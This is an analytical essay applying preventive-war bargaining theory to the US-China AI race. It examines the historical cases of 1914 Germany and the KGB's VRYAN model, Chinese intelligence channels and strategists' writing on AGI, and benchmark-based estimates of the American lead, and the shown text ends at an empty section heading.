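# Indicators Beijing could use to judge whether a US lead in AI is real and durable

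## When a rival's rise becomes a reason for war

A preventive war is one that a state starts now because it expects to be weaker later. It differs from a preemptive war, in which a state attacks because striking first brings an advantage. A government that fights a preventive war may expect no attack at all, but it worries about the balance of power some years ahead.

This old idea now applies to artificial intelligence (AI). The United States and China lead the world in developing AI, and many people who work on it expect it to change what the leading country can do militarily and economically. If Chinese leaders came to believe that AI was about to cause a large and permanent shift in power to the United States, they might act before the shift was complete. The most discussed place for such action is Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims and the United States helps to arm.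 *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the risk of war is significant in the period before one state builds artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

Chinese leaders would have to base such a belief on the models that American companies release, the chips and electricity behind them, the US military's use of AI, economic statistics, and whatever Chinese intelligence learns about American laboratories. Each of these is an indicator, meaning evidence Beijing can observe about whether a power shift is under way. A power shift is a change in what each of two states could win by fighting or threatening to fight.

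### Why rivals usually settle

War is puzzling because it does great harm to both sides. Two governments that can foresee roughly how a war would end could agree on that outcome beforehand without fighting. The political scientist James Fearon built the modern theory of war on this puzzle.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two parties who can either agree on how to divide $100 or fight for the whole sum. Fighting costs each of them $20, and each has an even chance of winning. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, suppose the stake is worth 1, state A wins a war with probability p, and the two states' costs of war are c_A and c_B. A will accept any share above p − c_A, and B will let A have any share below p + c_B. As long as war is costly, the first figure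 is lower than the second, and both states prefer any settlement that gives A a share between the two to war.

A strong army therefore gets a state a better bargain, but it does not explain why the state would fight. Fearon finds two main reasons why governments that calculate correctly can still fail to reach a bargain. The first is that each side has private information about its own forces and resolve, and a motive to exaggerate them. The second is a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer some deal to war but at least one cannot bind itself to keep it.

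### The condition for preventive war

Preventive war comes from a commitment problem. The rising state would like to promise that it will keep offering today's terms once it is stronger, but no court can enforce that promise, and by then it will gain by demanding more. The declining state can foresee this, and by fighting now it locks in the share that its present strength can win.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows how big the shift has to be. Write Δ for the increase in the rising state's chance of winning a war, and d for the fraction of the stake that a war would destroy for good. If both states value the future almost as much as the present, the declining state fights when

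Δ(1 − d) > d

The left side is what the declining state gains by fighting now and not later, and the right side is what the war costs.

Suppose, using invented figures, that China is the declining state. It would win a war today with probability 0.6 but after the shift with probability 0.3, so Δ is 0.3, and war would destroy a fifth of the stake. Fighting today gives China 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the stake on average. If China waits, the United States could get 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 by fighting and will settle for no less, which leaves China with 0.44 at best. China therefore does better by fighting today. If the shift were 20 points instead of 30, the United States could insist on only 0.48, and China would keep 0.52 by staying at peace. With these figures, China does better by fighting today only if the shift is larger than 25 points.

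The shift in power needed to justify war rises quickly with the share of the stake that war would destroy. If war destroys a tenth of the stake, a fall of a little over 11 percentage points in the declining state's chance of winning is enough. If it destroys a third, the fall must exceed 50 points. If it destroys half, even a fall from certain victory to certain defeat does not justify fighting, which is one reason to expect nuclear weapons to restrain a state that sees its power declining.

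Fearon's own condition looks slightly different, because he treats the cost of war as a single payment and not as permanent damage. The declining state B attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, and δ is the weight that the states give to the next period relative to the present one. As δ approaches 1, the right side shrinks towards zero and almost any lasting shift will do. Powell's version keeps a real threshold however patient the states are, and it suits a war that would wreck much of what the two sides were fighting over.

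Fearon argues that two states can fight even when they agree completely about which is stronger. The declining state may attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown, even if it does not fear being attacked. The rising state has a reason to demand more later even if its leaders are moderate and would rather avoid war, so a friendly administration in Washington would not remove the concern for Beijing. Fearon also notes that the rising state could hand over or limit some of its new strength to give its rival less reason to attack.

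The usual account treats China as the rising power. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (Liu and Wen, 2021), for example, models the United States as a declining power that may start a trade war to hold China back. The argument is harder to apply with the roles reversed, because the United States is already very strong. *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* (Debs, 2024) points out that a shift of a given size is more dangerous when the rising state starts out weak, since the declining state then has more to gain by fighting at once. In the example above, a United States that already had an 80 percent chance of victory could gain at most another 20 points, too few to reach the threshold for war. The preventive argument therefore fits China best close to its own coast, where it is strong today.

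### Four things Beijing would have to believe

The condition breaks down into separate beliefs, and evidence for one of them may say nothing about the others.

A US lead in AI would give Chinese leaders a reason for war only if they thought the resulting shift in power would be large. A better chatbot, or even a richer American economy, would matter only to the extent that it changed what the United States could win by force or threat.

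They would also have to think the change would be fast, because a slow one leaves time for compensation. Suppose, with the same figures as before, that the balance moves gradually and that China discounts the future at 3 percent a year. If the change took two and a half years or more, the United States could in principle keep the peace by conceding the entire stake in the meantime. If it took ten years, conceding about 60 percent would be enough. If it took only months, the United States would have almost nothing to trade.

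The shift also has to last, but it need not be permanent. A temporary lead can do permanent harm if its holder has time to turn it into a lasting gain, such as a settlement imposed under threat. If a Chinese laboratory could match an American advance before any army had used it, the advance would not affect bargaining between the two countries.

Finally, *action now would have to stop the shift*, or at least secure China's share before the shift happened. Fearon and Powell assume this in their models, where the winner of a war takes everything and keeps it. But China could win a war over Taiwan and still face the same American laboratories afterwards, with larger budgets and fewer scruples. This is probably the weakest part of the argument as it applies to AI.

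All four have to hold. A leader who gave each a 70 percent chance and thought them unrelated would give all four together only a 24 percent chance. In practice they are related, because a system that could speed up its own improvement would make the shift both larger and faster. The true figure would therefore be higher, but a leader can be fairly sure of each step and still doubt the conclusion.

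### Germany and Russia in 1914

Germany before the First World War is the standard example, because German leaders could see the shift coming and estimate when it would happen. Russia had lost a war to Japan in 1905 and was too weak for several years to threaten anyone in central Europe. Good harvests after 1909 then filled its treasury, and in 1910 it reorganised its army to mobilise faster. *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914* (Stevenson, 2016) describes two further steps. In December 1913 Russia and France concluded a railway agreement that would let Russia move its mobilised divisions to the front up to 30 percent faster by 1917–18. On 7 July 1914, nine days after the assassination at Sarajevo, the Russian legislature gave final approval to the "Great Programme", a four-year expansion of the army. According to Mental Floss' *WWI Centennial*, the programme called for half a million more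 men by 1917, which would have brought the peacetime army to nearly two million.

These figures bore directly on German war planning. The General Staff meant to send most of its forces against France first, and faster Russian railways endangered that plan. Germany could not easily respond with a buildup of its own. As Stevenson explains, the government had paid for its 1913 army law with a one-off wealth tax that needed Socialist votes, and another round would have been very hard to finance. German leaders therefore had reason to think the shift would be large, soon and lasting. Their generals also told them that Germany still had a chance of winning a war in 1914. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, said that year that Germany was still more or less a match for its enemies but that in two or three years he would not know how to deal with them. The chancellor, Theobald von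 Bethmann Hollweg, later conceded that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war".

*New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) reports both remarks in an exchange that shows how much scholars still disagree about them. Marc Trachtenberg accepts that preventive thinking shaped German policy but finds that some French officers also wanted war sooner rather than later. Dale Copeland replies that France and Russia preferred the status quo and prepared to fight only because they saw, correctly, that Germany was intent on war. Stephen Schuker objects that German leaders had no intelligence showing that a rearmed Russia would turn hostile. Two other historians, Hew Strachan and Thomas Otte, deny that Bethmann was thinking in preventive terms at all.

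Bethmann made his admission in 1918, when he had reason to share the blame with the generals, so Moltke's prewar words are better evidence. Schuker's objection matters a good deal for the question of guilt but less for the theory, because in Fearon's account a stronger Russia would have pressed harder in the Balkans whatever its intentions.

In *Better Now Than Later*, Snyder (2014) asks why all the continental great powers regarded 1914 as a good moment for war. If time was on Russia's side, Russia and France should have wanted to wait. Snyder takes this as a sign of the limits of bargaining theory. It is also a reason not to assume that two governments will read the same trend in the same way.

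The most careful accounts treat the preventive motive as a contributing cause of the First World War. Fearon thinks it made Berlin much more willing to risk war, but doubts that it produced the war by itself. Stevenson calls the arms race and the shifting balance a necessary precondition of the war but not a sufficient explanation. Soldiers have also believed that a window was closing much more often than wars have followed. 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions* recounts that the elder Moltke, uncle of the chief of staff in 1914, asked for a preventive war in 1875 and again in 1887, and that Alfred von Schlieffen, a later chief of the General Staff, did so in 1905. Political leaders refused each time.

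### What preventive action could mean, and why Taiwan matters

Beijing would have choices short of war. It could try to sabotage American data centres, withhold materials that chipmakers need, or steal the technology to catch up. Liu and Wen cite work by the political scientist Peter Schram showing that a declining power can sometimes use low-level conflict to slow its rival's rise enough to make a full war unnecessary.

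The gravest possibility is that China would blockade or invade Taiwan earlier than it otherwise would. Beijing's claim to the island is much older than modern AI, so it already has a motive. Chinese leaders would only need to believe that AI would make success less likely in five years than it is now.

Taiwan is also where the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including those American companies use to train their AI models. Unlike a fight over most other territory, a blockade of Taiwan would both press Beijing's territorial claim and slow American AI progress, by cutting the supply of new processors.

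Fearon discusses territory of this kind, whose possession itself changes the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, largely because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Powell shows that in such cases, as with other power shifts, bargaining is sure to fail only if the transfer would move the balance by a large jump. Taiwan's factories make such a jump more plausible, which makes it harder for Washington to trade concessions over the island for calm.

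However, the chip argument for attacking has limits. Processors already installed in American data centres would keep working. Chinese companies would lose supplies too, and the factories might well not survive the fighting. TSMC is also building plants in Arizona, so the damage that a blockade could do to American AI should fall over time, but that gives anyone in Beijing who values this leverage a reason to use it soon.

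### How to judge an indicator

Suppose that an analyst in Beijing has to decide how much weight to give a particular sign of American progress. Five questions help.

- **Can Beijing see it?** The German General Staff could follow Russian rearmament through budgets, parliamentary votes and railway works. A result that never leaves a company's own computers is a different matter.
- **What is its diagnostic value?** This is how much likelier the observation is if the shift is real and lasting than if it is not. A sign that would appear either way tells the analyst nothing, however impressive it looks.
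- **How early does it come?** The Franco-Russian railway agreement gave Germany about four years' notice. Performance in battle would be far better evidence of strength, but it arrives too late to be of use.
- **How hard is it to fake?** In Fearon's model, a state's costless announcements change neither its rival's demands nor the risk of war, since every state would like others to think it tough. Before 1904 Japan knew that its army was better than Russia supposed. It could not simply say so, because the Russians had no reason to believe it and because explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan. A railway is more convincing than a speech because it costs money whether or not anyone is watching.
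- **Which of the four beliefs does it bear on?** Evidence that American AI is very capable may leave open how long the lead will last, and it says nothing about whether a blockade would end it.

Analysts can quantify diagnostic value with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the diagnostic value. If an analyst starts with a 20 percent belief that a large and lasting shift is under way, the odds are 1 to 4. A sign then appears that is four times more likely if the shift is real than if it is not. The odds become 4 to 4, or 50 percent.

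Suppose the shift is real in 20 of 100 imaginary worlds, and the sign appears in 80 percent of those 20 worlds and 20 percent of the other 80. The sign then appears in 16 worlds of each kind, so an analyst who sees it should put the chance of a real shift at 50 percent. It is absent in 4 of the worlds with a real shift and 64 of those without one, so an analyst who doesn't see it should lower the chance from the initial 20 percent to about 6 percent.

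A second sign of the same strength would raise the odds from even to 4 to 1, or 80 percent, but only if it were independent of the first, which it often is not. Suppose an American company releases a new model, it sets records on public tests, and technology shares jump the next morning. If investors were reacting to the test results, the jump would have come whether or not a lasting shift was under way, and belief should stay at 50 percent. The analyst has to ask how much likelier a lasting shift makes the second sign, *given that the first has already appeared*. If the answer is 1.25 times, belief rises to 56 percent, not 80. Similarly, a German officer in 1914 who read about the Great Programme in a newspaper, an attaché's report and a colleague's memorandum had three accounts of the same Russian army expansion.

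## How Beijing judges American power in AI

Evidence about American AI reaches China's leaders through officials, officers, scholars and businesspeople, who decide what to pass on and how to explain it. The Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Communist Party, would decide whether to start a war. Xi Jinping would have the most say, since he heads the party and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. What these leaders read is secret, but outsiders know a fair amount about the institutions that serve them, and some of the staff publish.

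### Who reports on the United States

Many parts of the Chinese state study America. Inside the party, the Central Policy Research Office drafts the main policy documents, and the office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission coordinates foreign policy. The foreign ministry has embassies and a think tank, and the industry ministry has a research academy that follows foreign technology. The Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, backs the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, whose America specialists write for both officials and the public. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has an intelligence bureau, the Academy of Military Sciences and the National Defense University.

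Much of their work goes to leaders as "internal reference" reports, which circulate only among officials. A leader who finds one useful writes a comment on it, which can change a budget or make a career. Scholars also lecture the Politburo at its study sessions, and the April 2025 session was on AI. Company heads sometimes speak to leaders in person. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI company DeepSeek, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang in January 2025 and another with Xi the following month.

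Reports that reach leaders through different channels may not be independent, since five institutes may all be writing about the same American model release. Authors who compete for leaders' comments also have a reason to avoid unwelcome conclusions. In January 2021 Xi told senior officials that time and momentum were on China's side, so an analyst who thinks AI is turning the long-run balance towards the United States has to contradict him. But an official who wants money for chips has a reason to make the American lead look frightening, and outsiders can only guess which pressure is stronger.

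### Scoring national power

Since the 1980s Chinese researchers have tried to express the strength of a whole country as one number, which they call *comprehensive national power*. The simplest versions are weighted sums:

power = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a country's score on one component, such as its economy, and each w is that component's weight. The weights add up to 1. In *China Debates the Future Security Environment* (2000), the American analyst Michael Pillsbury reproduces the weights that a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences used. Domestic economic activity counted for 28 percent, science and technology for 15, and foreign economic activity for 13. Military capability and social development counted for 10 percent each. Natural resources, the government's ability to steer the country, and diplomacy counted for 8 percent each.

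An index like this keeps an analyst from mistaking a lead in one weapon for a lead in everything, but it is poorly suited to a technology like AI. If the United States scores 100 on every component and an AI lead then lifts its science and technology score to 120, its total rises only to 103. The index would rise further if AI later strengthened the American economy and armed forces, but only once those gains appeared in the statistics, which is late for a government that wants to act before a shift is complete.

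A sum also lets one strength make up for another, so plentiful minerals can offset missing chips on paper. And the total measures a country's overall strength, while the case for preventive war depends on the chance of winning a particular war, such as one in the Taiwan Strait.

Analysts' hopes can easily influence how they weight the components of a national power score. Hu Angang, an economist at Tsinghua University, concluded in 2017 that China had already overtaken the United States in comprehensive national power. The next year, a group of Tsinghua alumni petitioned for his dismissal, saying he had misled policymakers and the public. It is not publicly known whether Xi or his colleagues use such scores.

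### The KGB's computer model

The Soviet Union built a power score into its system for warning of war. In the late 1970s the KGB, its main intelligence service, began running a computer model called VRYAN, a Russian abbreviation for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The best account of it is a 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB) in the United States.

The model drew on a database of about 40,000 weighted elements. Soviet specialists reportedly chose them from the military, political and economic factors they thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. The model calculated Soviet power as a percentage of American power, and the KGB sent the results to the Politburo every month.

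| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 100 | The United States (fixed) |
| 70 | A comfortable margin for the Soviet Union |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The Soviet score in 1984 |
| 40 | The threshold of dangerous inferiority |

The KGB assumed that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it gained decisive superiority, and it wanted the score to show when the US was close to that point. Some KGB staff had expected technical progress to raise the Soviet score, but it fell. By 1984 it was five points above the threshold at which the KGB and the military would have told political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. A partly censored sentence in the PFIAB review mentions a preemptive Soviet attack within a few weeks of the score crossing that threshold.

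By then the Soviet intelligence services had been on alert for three years. In 1981 they had begun a programme to look for signs that the United States was preparing to attack, and in 1983 a war scare broke out in the Soviet Union. Some Western observers dismissed the scare as propaganda, but a CIA study (1997) concluded that the fears were probably genuine.

The model may have been roughly right about Soviet weakness. Simulations by American intelligence suggested that after a surprise attack the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads it needed for its military aims. But the KGB misjudged what Washington would do with such an advantage. It had assumed from the start that superiority leads to attack, so none of the model's 40,000 elements could have shown otherwise. A weak Soviet economy would have lowered the score whatever the Americans intended, so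 a low score was almost no evidence of their intentions. History also gave reason to doubt the assumption, since only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and it did not use them on the Soviet Union.

The thresholds had no better foundation. The KGB had no past cases to show that a superpower attacks once the score falls below 40. A fall from 45 to 40 is only 11 percent, and a different choice of weights could easily have changed the score by that much.

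PFIAB suspected that the model's scores impressed Soviet leaders because the model looked scientific and nearly all of the leaders had trained as engineers. American analysts thought in 1988 that the scores might have added to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters. But PFIAB found no sign that the Politburo made contingency plans based on the scores, and it could not tell how much they influenced the Politburo's thinking.

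American analysts also erred in two 1984 estimates, confidently concluding that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack and explaining away facts that did not fit. PFIAB recommended writing out each plausible account of what the other side believes, with a rough probability and the consequences of wrongly rejecting it. Wrongly dismissing the Soviet fear was more dangerous than wrongly accepting it, because Washington might then have staged exercises that Moscow mistook for preparations for an attack. Anyone estimating what Beijing believes about AI has the same problem, with much less evidence.

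### What catches a leader's eye

Leaders may pay less attention to scores than their analysts do. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) compares how leaders and intelligence services judged an adversary's intentions. It covers Britain's view of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and the American view of the Soviet Union under Jimmy Carter and in Ronald Reagan's second term. Intelligence services relied on what they had the staff and expertise to count, mainly the adversary's weapons. Leaders gave more weight to vivid information, especially their own impressions from meeting the other side. Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev largely through their summits, while American intelligence agencies were still concentrating on Soviet forces.

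All three cases concern democracies, and Yarhi-Milo studied judgments about intentions, not strength, so applying her findings to Xi and AI takes some extrapolation. But they do fit one recent report, the Atlantic Council's *Dispatch from Beijing*, on a late 2025 meeting between a delegation from two American think tanks and senior Chinese officials who negotiate with Washington. According to the report, the officials were confident about relations because China controls rare earths (metals that American industry needs) and because President Trump had been so friendly to Xi in person at their October summit.

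The best-measured Chinese reaction to an AI result also followed a vivid event, the March 2016 match in which AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, Xiao's 2025 Columbia University dissertation, examines more than 11,000 Chinese military publications from around that time. To estimate what would have happened without AlphaGo, Xiao builds a comparison from a weighted mix of cases that the match did not affect and that had followed a similar path before it. PLA writing on military AI rose significantly after the match relative to that comparison. Xiao calls the match China's "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that shocked the United States.

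Xiao also reads the texts as showing that Chinese military researchers took the abilities of DeepMind, a London-based company with an American owner, as a sign of American power. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals, draw the lesson that adversaries may see close ties between American companies and their government even where few exist. A laboratory that releases a model for commercial reasons may therefore unintentionally signal American state power.

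A rise in publications doesn't necessarily mean that leaders have changed their beliefs, since military researchers write about what their superiors will fund. AlphaGo had no direct military use, and its success at Go was no basis for inferring a lasting American advantage. How strongly China reacts to an AI result may depend more on how dramatic the result is than on what it proves.

### What Chinese strategists have written about AGI

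Chinese writing about AI and war mostly concerns tools that already exist. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), published that January in PLA Daily, the armed forces' official newspaper, is an exception. It discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Rong and Hu both work at the National Defense University, which trains China's most senior commanders. Hu held the rank of major general and was chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system.

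The two officers argue that AGI would do more than improve existing weapons, chiefly because it would speed up scientific progress itself. They compare the common view of AI, as merely an improvement to those weapons, with cyberwarfare, which many countries once expected to transform war and which now looks somewhat overrated. They expect AGI to favour the attacker so strongly that striking first becomes the best defence, and they warn that a much weaker side might get no chance to act. Their closing advice includes guarding against an adversary's surprise strike with AGI.

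Some of this resembles the first two beliefs that preventive war requires, that the shift in power would be large and that it would be fast. But the article suggests that the shift would not last, since Rong and Hu think AGI would spread between countries much more easily than nuclear weapons. They also note that it is easy to overestimate an adversary's abilities because nobody has experience with AGI in battle. They mostly describe the danger of preemption and say little about a slow loss of position.

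PLA Daily's editors check articles against official positions, so the article's views were allowed in public, but that does not make them doctrine. The article's English translator has seen no follow-up. Military writing in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical questions such as procurement and how to use DeepSeek's models.

Scholars who deal regularly with Americans write more calmly. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collects five essays from a Tsinghua research centre that has held 14 rounds of unofficial AI talks with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. One contributor, Qi Haotian, worries that AI-guided reconnaissance could let the stronger side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces. The weaker side might then face a "use it or lose it" choice. He does not say which country he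 means, but China has a much smaller nuclear arsenal than the US.

Another contributor, Lu Chuanying, writes that the United States concentrates money and computing power in a few companies that push for the most capable model, while China spreads AI through its economy and treats general intelligence as a kind of infrastructure. He thinks the American route to AGI has strong potential for breakthroughs in the short run but could get stuck if its one technical approach stops working. Someone who shares this view could watch the United States pull ahead for several years without concluding that the lead would last. The essays are in English and came out shortly after Xi and Trump agreed to start government talks on AI, so they are partly a message to Washington.

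### Warnings from companies, reassurance from the press

Chinese AI companies can tell their government how far behind they are, but they have interests of their own. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) reported that in January 2026 senior figures from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu publicly warned that China had little chance of catching up with the leading American laboratories. They blamed American limits on chip exports. Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones.

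One analyst suggested that the executives were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful American chip. If Beijing was about to decide on chip imports, they had a reason to sound gloomy whether or not the gap was growing. Their warnings could still be true, and are more credible than a boast would have been, because companies that want investors and customers do not usually advertise that they are losing.

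Official media have carried more optimistic figures. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (October 2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record, citing the American research firm Bloomberg Intelligence. It also quoted a Tsinghua dean who thought China was two to three months behind. The article listed Zhipu, now called Z.ai, among the companies close to the frontier, although a Zhipu official had been among those giving the warning nine months earlier.

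Newspaper reports of test scores suggest the gap is closing, while the companies say they lack the resources to close it for good. Both can be true, since the scores measure existing models and the resources are needed to produce the next one. Chinese officials presumably hear both accounts, but there is no public record of which they find more convincing.

### Does Beijing take AGI seriously?

Whether China's leaders think an *American* AGI would shift the balance of power bears directly on preventive war. Most of the public evidence is about a separate, less directly relevant question, which is whether China is trying to build AGI itself.

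The case that Beijing is not racing for AGI rests mainly on its plans. Its AI+ Action Plan of August 2025 sets targets for adoption (70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030) but none for reaching human-level AI. Lu writes that Chinese strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI, and the RAND researcher Kyle Chan notes that official accounts of the April 2025 Politburo session did not mention it. China's leaders already thought of AI as a set of uses, such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation, when the country wrote its national AI plan in 2017, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). American Affairs, a US policy journal, reports that the most influential Chinese view treats AI like electricity, whose benefits go to whoever finds the best uses for it.

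Matthew Johnson makes the opposing case in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, arguing that Chinese local governments began writing AGI into their programmes in 2020 and that the AI+ plan made it national policy. Part of this dispute is about translation. The Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean "artificial general intelligence" or merely "general-purpose AI", and much of Johnson's evidence fits the second meaning at least as well. Rong and Hu avoided the ambiguity by using the English letters "AGI" in their Chinese text.

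China's companies are less ambiguous about AGI, which the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have both named as their goal. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, reports that a leaked record of a May 2026 investor meeting shows the same ambition in DeepSeek's founder. Martin Chorzempa, an economist Thompson interviewed, believes Chinese firms are more committed to AGI than most observers think, though he calls himself an outlier. The firms' founders do get meetings with Xi and Li, so the idea has at least one way to reach China's top leaders.

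Some Chinese researchers also expect a different path to AGI. In *China's Embodied AI*, Chang, Weber and Chou (2025) document state support for AI in robots and drones, intended partly to reach general intelligence through contact with the physical world. Zilan Qian, a researcher quoted by Thompson, suspects that each country imagines a version of AGI that suits its own strengths, which are chips and software in America and factories and robots in China. If she is right, Beijing could misjudge an American software breakthrough because it was watching for a different kind of progress.

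*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, considers four interpretations of Chinese policy and finds a messy, still developing mix of all four. It concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI as it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so. That seems the safest reading of the public record. But the record is weakest on defence, which matters most here, because researchers who study Chinese policy documents can see little of that sector.

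The public record has even less on how Chinese leaders see American progress. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, told Thompson that Americans fit every new result, including each famous mathematical problem that AI solves, into a story about how near AGI is. He thinks China's leaders look at new evidence without that conclusion in mind. If he is right, any single American breakthrough would cause less alarm in Beijing than in Washington. But this is one expert's impression, and it is not known how the Politburo interpreted the mathematical results of 2026.

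In 2025 Harry Krejsa, a technology policy specialist, asked a panel in Washington why AI had not done more damage to US-China relations. He reasoned that if Xi believed what American laboratories say about their work, he would surely find even a narrow American lead almost intolerable. Rinehart (2025), in *China's AI Strategy*, took the question as a sign of how differently the two capitals see the technology. That may be right, but outward calm is weak evidence that Beijing doubts the laboratories. To use invented figures, a government that doubted them might stay calm 90% of the time, and one that believed them might still stay calm 50% of the time, because it had no good options or hoped to catch up. Calm would then be less than twice as likely from a government that doubted the laboratories as from one that believed them.

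Beijing might stay calm about a US lead in AI for several reasons. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may be unsure whether AI can give any country a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning superiority so great that its holder could impose its will on every other state and keep that position. It may accept that this is possible but doubt that the United States is on course for it, or that Washington would use it to threaten other countries' survival. Or it may expect to catch up in time. One dramatic demonstration might change Beijing's mind if it is calm because it thinks such an advantage impossible, but if it expects to catch up, it will watch its own laboratories as closely as America's.

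## Model releases and test scores

Beijing can learn a good deal about a new American frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) within days of its release. The developer publishes a price and the model's scores on standard tests, called benchmarks. Independent testers publish their own results, and Chinese engineers can try the model on real work.

The engineers' experience is probably the best of this evidence, because a company cannot easily fake it. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?", Qi Ruifeng, 2026) recounts a February 2026 announcement by the American company Anthropic that teams linked to three Chinese developers had exchanged more than 16 million messages with its Claude models through about 24,000 accounts. The Chinese companies have not confirmed all the details. Anthropic was complaining about copying, but a team that uses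 a model so heavily also learns what it can do.

Washington can still test Chinese models more thoroughly than Beijing can test American ones. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the numbers that make up the model and anyone can run it. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers. It tested American models with some safeguards switched off, to measure their full ability. Beijing can normally use those models only through the companies' own services, with the safeguards on, so it may underestimate what they can do, especially at hacking.

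Price is a rough guide to how much computing a model needs, and so to how many copies a country could run at once. CAISI (2026) found that, across seven tests, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro cost from 53 percent less to 41 percent more than an American model of similar ability. But companies can sell below cost to win customers. Qi Ruifeng notes that some newer American models combine high scores with low costs.

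### Where the published figures come from

Three estimates of the American lead circulated in 2026, each based on a different kind of measurement. In March, Stanford University's AI Index put the lead at 2.7 percent, and a Chinese economist put it at about seven months. In October, China Daily reported a lead of about 3 percent.

The 2.7 percent comes from votes. Visitors to the website Arena compare answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, has a rating of 1,503, and the best Chinese one, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, has 1,464. The difference of 39 points is 2.7 percent of the Chinese rating. Under the usual chess formula, the American model's chance of winning a vote is

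1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

Voters would therefore prefer the American answer about 56 percent of the time. That figure is meaningful, but the percentage gap between the ratings is not, because the rating scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the formula would predict the same votes, but the gap would fall to 1.6 percent. Stanford HAI nevertheless wrote that the gap had "effectively closed", and the Chinese business outlet Caixin reported the finding in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026).

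Bloomberg Intelligence, the source of China Daily's 3 percent figure, uses LiveBench, a ranking based on questions, puzzles and tasks. According to iFeng's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力* (2026), a Chinese news report, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, a gap of 2.3 points, or about 3 percent of the higher score. The gap is larger when measured by points missed, because DeepSeek's model missed 18.9 out of 100, 14 percent more than the 16.6 missed by Anthropic's. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

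Bloomberg Intelligence's own measure of the gap fell steeply even as other figures, 2.7 percent in March and 3 percent in October, might have suggested that nothing had changed. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the gap by Bloomberg Intelligence's measure averaged 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, then fell to 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June.

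The economist Luo Zhiheng gave the seven-month estimate in Caixin Global's *The U.S.-China AI Competition Has Entered Deep Waters* (2026). It probably came from the American research group Epoch AI, whose figure is the same. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, allowing for the difficulty of each, and calculates how long ago American models reached the best Chinese model's current score. Since 2023 the lag has averaged seven months but ranged from four to 14, so the average is a poor guide to the lag in any particular month.

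### What American government testers found

CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. The chance that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Each extra 400 points on the reporting scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. In April 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

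CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's own published results suggested a lag of only two months. In June Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and CAISI judged it about equal overall to an American model from six months earlier.

Chinese officials have reason to distrust tests run by CAISI, a US government body. But CAISI chose the tests before it saw the results, and many of the tests are public, so Chinese laboratories can repeat those.

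### From near parity to nine months behind

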